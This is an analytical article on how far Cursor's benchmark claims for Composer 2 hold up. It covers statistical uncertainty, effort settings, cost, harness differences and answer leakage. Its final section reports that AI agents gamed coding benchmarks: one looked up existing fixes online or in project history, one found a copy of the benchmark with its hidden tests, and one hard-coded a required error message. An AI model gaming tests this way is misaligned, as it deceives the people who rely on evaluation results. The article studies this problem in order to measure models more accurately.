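Partial credit also changes what a score measures. Only 26.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs on that benchmark earned full marks. Four weaker models would all have scored between 1% and 4% under pass-or-fail scoring, but with partial credit they ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three. A developer who wants to know how often an agent finishes the job might still prefer the pass-or-fail score.

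CursorBench's scores could also be less certain than the formula suggests because many of the tasks come from Cursor's own codebase, and several may involve the same service or library. A model that understands that service could pass them all, so ten such tasks may provide only as much information as three or four independent ones. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. An error that large would multiply the required number of tasks by nine. CursorBench's tasks are probably less closely related than questions about a single passage, but outsiders can't check this.

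The AI grader is another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined how results vary with the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. More data doesn't remove this kind of error. It matters for CursorBench's ranking mainly if a different grading model would change the order, and Cursor has published no test of that.

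### How effort settings change the ranking

Composer 2 came second in Cursor's results table, which has one row per model. It came third in the launch chart described by SiliconANGLE, behind GPT-5.4 at high and medium effort but ahead of it at low effort. The cost chart in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each at high, medium and low effort, but Cursor left out GPT-5.4's extra-high setting. If that setting scored higher still, Composer 2 would drop another place.

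GPT-5.4's 63.9 seems to be its high-effort score. If it is, and more effort doesn't lower the result, the medium-effort score must lie between Composer 2's 61.3 and 63.9. Composer 2 would then trail the medium setting by less than 2.6 points, and confirming a gap that small would take even more tasks than the 2,700 calculated above. If 63.9 is the medium-effort score, the high setting is probably further ahead.

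Comparing every model at "high" effort wouldn't settle whether the gaps are real, because each company decides what "high" means for each of its models. On Cursor's leaderboard in December 2026, high effort cost an average of $1.41 per task with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and $10.51 with its Fable 5.2. Each level trades score against cost and delay, as Epoch AI notes, so it is fairer to compare models' scores for the same amount of money or time. Cursor's strongest claim for Composer 2 was about cost.

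### What the cost comparison measures

Cursor's cost chart plots each model's CursorBench score against its median cost per task in dollars. The Cursor Research Team would have preferred to compare the computation each model used, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose it. Token counts are a poor substitute because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

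On that basis, it called Composer 2's trade-off "Pareto-optimal". A model is Pareto-optimal if no alternative in the comparison beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. GPT-5.4 at high effort doesn't disprove the claim, because it scores higher but costs more. A model that scored 62 and cost less than Composer 2 would disprove it. Several models can be Pareto-optimal at once, including a very weak one if it's the cheapest, so the term doesn't mean "best value". It also doesn't account for chance. A cheaper model that scored half a point lower wouldn't disprove the claim, even though a gap that small might be due to chance.

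The prices at launch, in dollars per million tokens, come from Cursor, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Composer 2 Fast | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15.00 |
| Composer 1.5 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

*GPT-5.4 cost $5.00 and $22.50 with very long prompts.*

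At these prices, Composer 2 cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 for input and a sixth as much for output. The saving on a real task could be much smaller, because an agent resends the conversation to the model at every step and companies charge a reduced "cached" rate for text the model has already processed. That rate was $0.20 for Composer 2, $0.35 for the Fast variant and $0.25 for GPT-5.4.

A long session might use a million cached tokens, 50,000 new input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, to take invented but plausible amounts. That would cost $0.26 with Composer 2, $0.54 with Composer 2 Fast and $0.60 with GPT-5.4. Composer 2 is less than half the price of GPT-5.4, but the default Fast variant is only about 10% cheaper. The technical report doesn't specify which variant the cost chart shows.

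The median cost can also differ from what a customer pays. If five tasks cost $0.10, $0.10, $0.20, $0.30 and $2.30, the median is $0.20 but the average is $0.60, and the bill depends on the average. Cursor's later leaderboards give average costs instead.

A bigger difficulty is that Cursor sets the price of its own model. Composer 1.5, released in February, cost seven times as much per token as Composer 2 did in March. Running costs may have fallen as well, but Cursor has published no figures for them. At the old price, the same model would have cost more per token than GPT-5.4. It also scored lower and, according to the technical report, used a similar number of tokens to other models. GPT-5.4 would therefore have been both cheaper and better, and Composer 2 would not have been Pareto-optimal.

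Prices in this market are a weak guide to running costs, because a vendor can price its model below cost to win customers or well above cost to make a profit. The Decoder reported that Cursor's consumer subscriptions were losing money, and that Cursor estimated a $200 Claude Code subscription could use about $5,000 of computing a month. Variants of a single model can also differ in cost per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, later measured $0.07 per task for the standard version of Composer 2.5 and $0.44 for the fast one.

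A caption in the technical report compares Composer 2's cost to serve with the prices other companies charge. Those prices may include a profit margin, so the comparison favors Cursor. There is some independent reason to think Composer 2 is cheap to run, since only a small part of the model is active at any one time and the Cursor Research Team thinks competing models are probably larger. But readers can't tell from the cost chart how much cheaper it is to run than those models. Cursor's price matters more to customers than its cost to serve, and Cursor could change that price.

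### Which March comparisons are secure

Repeating the calculation for the other nine models separates the results into clear groups. The last column uses Wang's shortcut for paired comparisons.

| Composer 2 against | Gap in points | Tasks needed if independent | Tasks needed if paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +25.3 | 28 | 14 |
| Composer 1 | +23.3 | 33 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | +18.6 | 54 | 26 |
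| Composer 1.5 | +17.1 | 64 | 31 |
| Opus 4.5 | +12.9 | 112 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | +4.8 | 800 | 400 |
| Opus 4.6 | +3.1 | 1,900 | 950 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | 2,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | +2.2 | 3,800 | 1,900 |

The smallest numbers are rough because the formula works best with 100 tasks or more. Each row applies only if the reader picked that comparison in advance. A standard correction for making all nine comparisons would double the figures.

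Composer 2's CursorBench leads over Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and both earlier Composer models are secure unless the benchmark has very few tasks or its tasks are very closely related. Composer 2 also beat all four on the two public benchmarks in Cursor's own harness, so luck is even less likely to explain the leads. Its CursorBench lead over Opus 4.5 is nearly as secure, although the two models were level on SWE-bench Multilingual.

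Composer 2's 4.8-point lead over GPT-5.2 is harder to judge. It could be significant if the models were tested on a few hundred tasks with several passes, but it could be luck if there were only a hundred tasks. Composer 2 is probably better at this kind of work, but the published figures don't establish that.

Composer 2 is close to tied with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4. The models may not be equally good, and Cursor's task-by-task results might show that one or more of the gaps are real. But a difference of two or three points in the published averages isn't enough reason to choose one model over another, especially when changing the effort setting could move a score by as much. Composer 2's place in the leading group is therefore much more certain than its second-place rank, and its low price in March was a better reason to choose it than its rank.

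## Reading the SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench scores

Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both benchmarks are public, so readers can see how many tasks they have and how the grading works. Other companies have also run many of the same models on them, and their scores often differ from Cursor's by several points, in one case by 12.5. Different harnesses probably cause much of this variation, although effort settings, refusals and hardware also contribute.

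### SWE-bench Multilingual

Kabir Khandpur built SWE-bench Multilingual with the team behind SWE-bench, an older benchmark made from Python projects. They introduced the new benchmark in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). It has 300 tasks from 42 open-source projects in nine programming languages, including C, Go, Java, PHP and Rust. Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers resolved the issue.

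One task comes from nlohmann/json, a C++ library for reading and writing JSON. The issue is 373 words long, and the developers resolved it by changing six lines across two files. An agent passes if its change fixes one test that failed on the old code and doesn't break 21 others that already passed. The change doesn't have to resemble the developers' own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Khandpur used for a first measurement in 2025, solved this task.

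All 300 tasks use this kind of grading. Khandpur ran the tests before and after applying the known fix, and discarded any task whose new tests already passed on the unrepaired code. Khandpur also rejected issues that had too little detail or whose tests would fail valid solutions, for example by requiring a specific error message. These checks partly address Jain's objection to automated tests, but they favor small, clearly described problems. About 95% of the known fixes change 110 lines or fewer, so the median CursorBench task, with 181 changed lines, is larger than almost all of these tasks.

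Composer 2's 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual is equivalent to about 221 solved tasks. That is about 23 more than Composer 1.5 (7.8 points) and 50 more than Composer 1 (16.8 points). In Khandpur's run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 128 tasks. Its success rate ranged from 29% in C and C++ to 58% in Rust, so an overall score can be a poor guide to performance in a particular language. Cursor has published only the overall score for Composer 2.

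Cursor's procedure left little room for tuning. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor put "please solve this github issue" before the issue text and gave no instructions about writing or running tests. A more elaborate prompt might have helped a little. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible, write its own tests first and look for the root cause, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.

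Cursor doesn't say how many times it ran the 300 tasks. It must have averaged several runs for at least some models, because a single complete run couldn't produce Composer 1.5's score of 65.9%. Solving 197 tasks would give 65.7%, and solving 198 would give 66.0%.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, with contributions from nearly 100 developers. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 and has 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 26 of them are software engineering tasks, and the rest cover 15 other categories such as system administration, security and data science. The maintainers rate four tasks as easy, 55 as medium and 30 as hard.

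*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of a task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment) to work in, a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check only the state of the container when the agent stops, so the agent can use any commands to get there. Each task also has a time limit.

The hard task bn-fit-modify requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes two approaches. Some models start by installing large data-science packages. If the container has a tight memory limit, it runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.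 Both approaches can work if there is enough memory.

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which means it solved about 55 of the 89 tasks on an average run. Composer 1.5 solved about 43 and Composer 1 about 36, putting them 13.8 and 21.7 points behind. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so small gaps represent very few tasks. Composer 2 did well by the standards of the official leaderboard, where the median of 142 published submissions was 44% and fewer than a third reached 60%, though those submissions included many older and smaller models.

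Cursor ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Harbor, the benchmark's official evaluation framework, with default settings, and averaged five runs for each pairing of model and agent. The launch post calls Harbor the "designated harness" for Terminal-Bench, which can be confusing because the agent also has its own harness. Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that Harbor works with any agent that can run in a container. Harbor starts the containers and applies the tests, while the agent's harness, which was Cursor's for Composer 2, supplies the prompt and tools.

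Cursor also added prompt instructions on where to put files and how to set up the environment. These could keep a correct answer from failing the tests because it was saved in the wrong place. Cursor hasn't published the instructions' wording or measured their effect. The Claude Code runs on the official leaderboard probably didn't have these instructions.

For other companies' models, the launch post says that Cursor took the higher of the official leaderboard score and the score from its own run. Taking the higher of two noisy measurements tends to raise the result. If both scores had a margin of error of 2.7 points either way, this rule would add about 0.8 points on average. The choice of harness can change a score by much more, as the results for Opus 4.6 show.

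### The three scores for Opus 4.6

Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 by 3.7 points or lost to it by 3.7, depending on which published score a reader uses. The official leaderboard also had a score in between:

| Opus 4.6 score | Source of the score | Harness | Composer 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0 | Official leaderboard | Claude Code | +3.7 |
| 62.9 | Official leaderboard | Terminus 2 | −1.2 |
| 65.4 | Anthropic | Terminus 2 | −3.7 |

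Terminus 2 is the reference harness that the Terminal-Bench team released with the benchmark, and it works with models from any company. It is much simpler than Claude Code. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus 2 as a loop in which the model sends keystrokes to a terminal that stays open throughout the task. Somewhat surprisingly, Opus 4.6 scored higher with Terminus 2 than with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

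Anthropic measured Opus 4.6's 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by running all 89 tasks 15 times in Terminus 2 at max effort. The model scored 61.1% at medium effort and 55.1% at low effort, so Composer 2's 61.7% is close to Opus 4.6's medium-effort result. Cursor's table labels the Opus 4.6 row "High", but the 65.4 in that row is a max-effort score.

The comparison with 58.0 is between two products, and Cursor reports that its product, running Composer 2, completed more of these tasks than Claude Code with Opus 4.6. This is a reasonable comparison for customers, since many people who use Opus 4.6 do so in Claude Code. The comparison with 65.4 is closer to a test of whether Composer 2 could match the best result Anthropic got from Opus 4.6, and it did not. The harness differs in both comparisons, so neither shows which model is better when both have the same tools.

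Cursor could have published such a comparison by running Opus 4.6 in its own harness, as it did on the other two benchmarks. If it did run this test and followed the rule in its launch post, Opus 4.6 must have scored 58.0 or lower in that harness.

The 62.9 score is harder to reconcile with that rule. TechInformed reported that the official leaderboard dated it 6 February, one day before the Claude Code entry and about six weeks before Composer 2's release. Using the highest official score for Opus 4.6 would have put that model ahead of Composer 2. Cursor seems to have applied the rule only to Claude Code results, and its footnote says that the Anthropic scores use that harness. But readers could easily miss the footnote, and VentureBeat's launch article, *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*, presented Composer 2 as beating Opus 4.6.

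Faults in the benchmark also seem to have lowered the 58.0 score. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1, which fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on software or online data that had changed since the team built them. Eight gave the agent too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests. For example, query-optimize asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

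Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose from 58.0 to 70.1 on the corrected version, the largest gain among the 14 pairings the team compared. Its score in Terminus 2 rose only from 62.9 to 63.8, so Claude Code replaced Terminus 2 as the higher-scoring harness for this model.

Composer 2 might have gained too. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives the results for all 14 pairings. The seven that used a company's own harness gained 7.1 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the seven that used Terminus 2. If Composer 2 gained 7.1 points, it would score about 69, roughly level with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. This is only an estimate, but it suggests the 3.7-point lead would probably have shrunk or disappeared on the corrected tasks.

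### GPT-5.4 and the refused tasks

GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 in Cursor's test and 75.1 in OpenAI's, a difference of 8.6 points. Part of this comes from five tasks that OpenAI's safety filters refused and that Cursor scored as zero. Since the benchmark has 89 tasks, the largest possible effect is easy to calculate:

5 / 89 × 100 = 5.6 points

If GPT-5.4 had solved all five every time, its score would have been 72.1, still 3.0 below OpenAI's figure. It's more realistic to assume that it would have solved them as often as the other 84. Its success rate on those was

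66.5 × 89 / 84 = 70.5

so the refusals would explain 4.0 of the 8.6 points, or a little under half. Both calculations assume that the filters refused the same five tasks on every run.

The refusals matter less for GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 64.8 in Cursor's test and 77.3 in OpenAI's. Three refused tasks can account for at most 3.4 points of the 12.5-point gap, and about 2.3 if the model would have solved them at its usual rate.

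Whether a refusal should count as zero depends on what the score is for. A developer whose request is blocked has no working solution, however capable the model is. But a zero doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could have done the task, and other users might not run into the same filter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says that the company blocks individual requests for some customers to protect against cyberattacks, and that this can produce false positives. Cursor was right to disclose the number of refusals, because readers can then adjust for them.

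The effort setting may explain some of the remaining gap, since OpenAI used its extra-high setting and Cursor may not have. OpenAI also ran the benchmark in a research environment that can behave slightly differently from its public products.

The harness may matter more. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.4 at 76.0 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, but at 55.1 in Terminus 2. Cursor's 66.5 is about halfway between them. GPT-5.4 seems to do worse in a general-purpose harness, and Cursor's could have lowered its score by several points even without any refusals.

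GPT-5.4 ranks above Composer 2 in Cursor's table either way. Its lead is 4.8 points if the refusals count as failures, and 13.4 with OpenAI's score. Cursor's treatment of refusals makes Composer 2 look closer to GPT-5.4 on this benchmark than it probably was.

### How much the harness can change a score

The results for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 show that a company's own harness can help its model or hurt it. Snorkel AI's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 include seven models that ran both in their maker's harness and in Terminus 2:

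| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.0 | 55.1 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.8 | 37.8 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 73.3 | 64.7 | +8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9 | 48.0 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 | 63.0 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4 | 51.7 | −4.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.0 | 62.9 | −4.9 |

The difference averages 9.2 points, ignoring its direction. GPT-5.4 ranks first of the seven models when each uses its maker's harness, but fourth when they all use Terminus 2. Some of the variation is due to chance because there are only 89 tasks, but chance is very unlikely to produce a 20-point gap between averages on the same tasks.

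Using Terminus 2 for every model makes the comparison more uniform, but not necessarily fairer. A model may have learned to edit files with a particular tool during training, and a harness without that tool removes an ability that the model's users would normally have. Scores from the makers' own harnesses are therefore more useful to a developer choosing between finished products. Someone building their own agent would learn more from the Terminus 2 scores.

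The hardware can also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest ones. Most of the improvement came after the limits rose above three times the benchmark's specifications, when the model could use approaches that needed more memory.

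Anthropic recommends skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented and matched. Composer 2's 3.7-point lead over Opus 4.6 in Claude Code is only slightly larger than that. Cursor says it used default settings, which makes a matched setup more likely, but the leaderboard runs may have used machines that enforced memory limits differently. Anthropic found that its own computing cluster stopped any container that briefly exceeded its memory limit, while the official leaderboard's provider was more lenient.

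### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual

On SWE-bench Multilingual, all four models for which Cursor gives two scores did worse in its harness than in their makers' own reports. The two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, lost the most:

| Model | Cursor's harness | Self-reported | Difference | Composer 2's lead in Cursor's harness | Composer 2's lead over self-reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
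| Opus 4.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −4.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | 73.8 | 76.2 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| GLM-5 | 66.9 | 73.3 | −6.4 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 73.0 | −7.9 | +8.6 | +0.7 |

Factors other than the harness also contribute to these differences. For example, Anthropic's score for Opus 4.6 is an average of 25 runs at max effort instead of high. Companies also have an incentive to publish the configuration in which their model does best. Memory probably explains little of the gap on this benchmark. When Anthropic gave an agent five times as much memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, its score rose by only 1.5 points.

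Composer 2's lead over Kimi K2.5, the model it started from, changes the most depending on whose score is used. In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher, or about 26 more tasks. Against Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5, the lead is 0.7 points, or about two tasks. The technical report describes the two models' performance on this benchmark as "similar".

The 8.6-point difference is a fair estimate of the gain for people who use the model in Cursor, but it may overstate how much better the model became at fixing bugs in general. The 0.7-point difference may understate that improvement, since Moonshot could have chosen a setup that suited Kimi K2.5 especially well. Running both models in a harness that neither company designed would help separate the two effects.

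Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 is more certain on Terminal-Bench. It leads by 14.4 points when Kimi K2.5 runs in Cursor's harness, and still leads by 10.9 points when compared with Moonshot's score of 50.8. Cursor's training therefore seems to have improved the model's command-line work more clearly than its ability to fix small, well-described issues. Kimi K2.5 was already good at fixing those, which may have left less room for improvement.

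The harness can also change the order of other companies' models. Wizwand's *Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual*, which collects published results, lists scores from the OpenHands agent framework of 73.3 for GLM-5, 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 72.0 for GPT-5.2. In Cursor's harness, GPT-5.2 led with 68.3, followed by GLM-5 with 66.9 and Kimi K2.5 with 65.1. The gaps are small enough for chance to explain some of the change, and the OpenHands result for GPT-5.2 used an extra-high effort setting that Cursor may not have used. Still, the change in order is another reason not to treat a ranking from one harness as the models' general order.

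GLM-5 scored 59.6 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, 3.4 points above the 56.2 that its maker reported. The harness therefore doesn't lower every outside model's score, and readers can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to each one. Cursor published the higher score even though it cuts Composer 2's lead over GLM-5 from 5.5 points to 2.1, which is evidence against the idea that Cursor deliberately handicapped its competitors.

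### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

Newer models have scored well above Composer 2's 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The top entry on the official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the NexAU-AHE harness, reached 84.7%. On version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex CLI, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in October with 87.6% in Terminus 2. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 91.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which divides the work among several agents.

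Scores on version 2.1 still depend on who runs the test, and four results for GPT-5.5 span nearly 10 points. OpenAI reported 88.0%, while Anthropic measured about 81% in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, according to R&D World. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard listed 83.4% in Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

The maintainers replaced the tasks because so many models were scoring close to the top. Version 3.0, released in July 2026, has 74 harder tasks. Terminal-Bench reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8% on it, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1. In August, version 4.0 removed eight tasks, revised others and gave agents up to eight hours for each task. By late November, Copilot Fusion led version 4.1 with 71.2%, followed by Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each. Composer 2's score of 61.7 isn't directly comparable to these, even though the numbers are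 close, because its tasks were much easier. Terminal-Bench requires new runs whenever the tasks or the agent's resources change.

The 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual haven't changed, and SWE-bench still lists the benchmark. Scores on its Python counterpart, SWE-bench Verified, have little room left to rise. Opus 5 reached 97.0% in September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and Vals AI no longer runs that benchmark on new models. Newer tests with SWE-bench in their names are much harder. In late November, Opus 5.5 had the top score on both SWE-bench CLI (16.6%), which uses changes that span several files, and Senior SWE-bench (39.3%), which uses senior-level engineering tasks.

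## Checking whether answers had leaked

Nobody has published a measurement of how much of Composer 2's 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual came from answers it already knew or could look up. The closest evidence is Cursor's June 2026 audit of its successor, Composer 2.5, whose score on the same benchmark fell from 79.15% to 71.60% when Cursor blocked the main ways of finding existing fixes. CursorBench is better protected because its tasks are private, but Cursor later disclosed that another model, Grok 4.5, had been trained on a copy of Cursor's code.

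### Contamination and run-time leakage

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers. Run-time leakage occurs when a model finds an existing answer during the test. Suppose a project fixed a bug in 2023 and a benchmark asks for that fix. A contaminated model might write the fix from memory, while a model that had never seen the fix might find it on the project's website during the test and copy it. Both fixes would pass the automated tests.

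Contamination is hard to spot in an ordinary run because remembered code can look just like code the model has worked out. Researchers therefore test a model's memory directly. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a study of SWE-bench Verified, researchers give the model a task's ID and a few pieces of the issue, and reveal more each round, but don't let it open the project's files. They check whether it can name the files that changed, explain the fix or reproduce the patch.

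Comparing the model's code with the original can also reveal copying. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the share of 12-token sequences in an agent's code that also occur in the original program. The highest overlap was 98% for Claude Fable 5 and 33% for Opus 4.6. Because models from the same company can differ this much, results for other models are a poor guide to what Composer 2 had memorized.

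A model that does much better on old bugs than on those fixed after its training is probably contaminated too. SWE-bench breaks down results by year for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The model solved 46.2% of the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks from 2024 and 43.8% of those from 2025. The difference is small, but only 16 tasks date from 2025, so the 2025 figure has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. The other 284 tasks are from 2024 or earlier, so nearly all the fixes had been public for over a year when Composer 2 came out.

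Run-time leakage is easier to detect, because the log of a run shows what the agent searched for and opened. Testers can also block access to the answers and see whether the score falls. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and removes all project history from after the issue. But blocking access doesn't remove answers the model memorized in training, so a model whose score holds up could still be contaminated.

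### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because models had memorized some of the answers and many of the tasks they failed had faulty tests. It published the evidence in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

The first clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. But GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

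OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. Each of the three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave precise details of one fix when given only the task's ID.

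GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases, and its staff reviewed the published examples by hand. The results are good evidence that the models had already seen some of the solutions. They can't be used to correct a score, because they don't show how often a model relies on memorized solutions in a normal test, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected.

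For the faulty tests, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One imported a function by name, although the task description never mentioned that name.
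- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks.

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the description doesn't give, an honest solution usually fails, but a model that has memorized the original fix can use the right name and pass.

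SWE-bench Multilingual is also vulnerable to memorization because its tasks, too, come from public projects. It may have fewer faulty tests, since Khandpur rejected tasks whose tests would fail valid solutions. In his March 2026 post, Jain lists it among the benchmarks whose tasks end up in training data and inflate scores. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the benchmark for signs of memorization when releasing Opus 4.7 and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Cursor doesn't describe a similar screen for Composer 2's score of 73.7.

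### Cursor's June 2026 audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but Cursor found that Opus 4.8 was looking up many of the answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor that examined 731 runs of Opus 4.8 at max effort. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so this was probably one run per task. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full record of each run, but not whether the solution had passed, so the result couldn't influence its judgment. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix, rather than worked it out, in 63% of the successful runs.

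Opus 4.8 mostly found existing fixes in two places. In 57% of all runs, it found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of all runs, it found the fix in the task's copy of the project history, which still included changes made after the bug report. The 63% figure is a share of successful runs only.

A few cases were more blatant. One agent found an online copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they required into its code.

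Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, but Cursor also ran a second experiment that didn't depend on its judgment. It built a strict harness that replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked the internet, except for approved sites that supply software packages. Cursor then reran the models on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
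|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 high | 76.80 | 73.30 | 3.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 high | 76.11 | 75.22 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
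| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |

*Jain gives only the size of the drop for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.*

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5's drop equals about 23 of the 300 tasks. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place in the standard harness to last in the strict one. Opus 4.6 at max effort rose from 15th to eighth because its score dropped so little.

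A model that retrieved a fix might have solved the task without it. If the audited runs are the ones that scored 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking the routes lowered its score by only 14.1 points, about a quarter of those 55, so it probably still passed most of those tasks. It may have worked out the solutions, or it may have remembered some of them from training, which the strict harness can't prevent.

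The strict harness could also have lowered scores unfairly by blocking online documentation that developers normally use. Opus 4.6's scores fell only slightly, which suggests that this had little effect on these benchmarks. Scores could also still be too high, because the approved package sites may carry later releases of a project that already contain the fix. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of the AI company Poolside, reports that agents looked for solutions in package registries after Poolside had blocked easier routes.

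Jain adds two caveats about the size of the drops:

- **Prompts.** The models tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Different instructions would give different drops.
- **Outdated test images.** A test image is the packaged copy of a project and its software that an agent works in. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its images, but Cursor's copies were older. Up-to-date images would close the history route, though not the web route, which Opus 4.8 used far more often.

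In another example from Jain's post, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data, but the version of jq installed in the image already had the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution.

Other groups have found the same two routes. At Poolside, a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, because it had learned to find fixes in the project history. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual had this flaw to a lesser extent. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, blocked the history route and access to GitHub before running its own tests. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The harnesses differed, but the result fits Cursor's finding that Opus 4.6 gained little from looking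 up answers.

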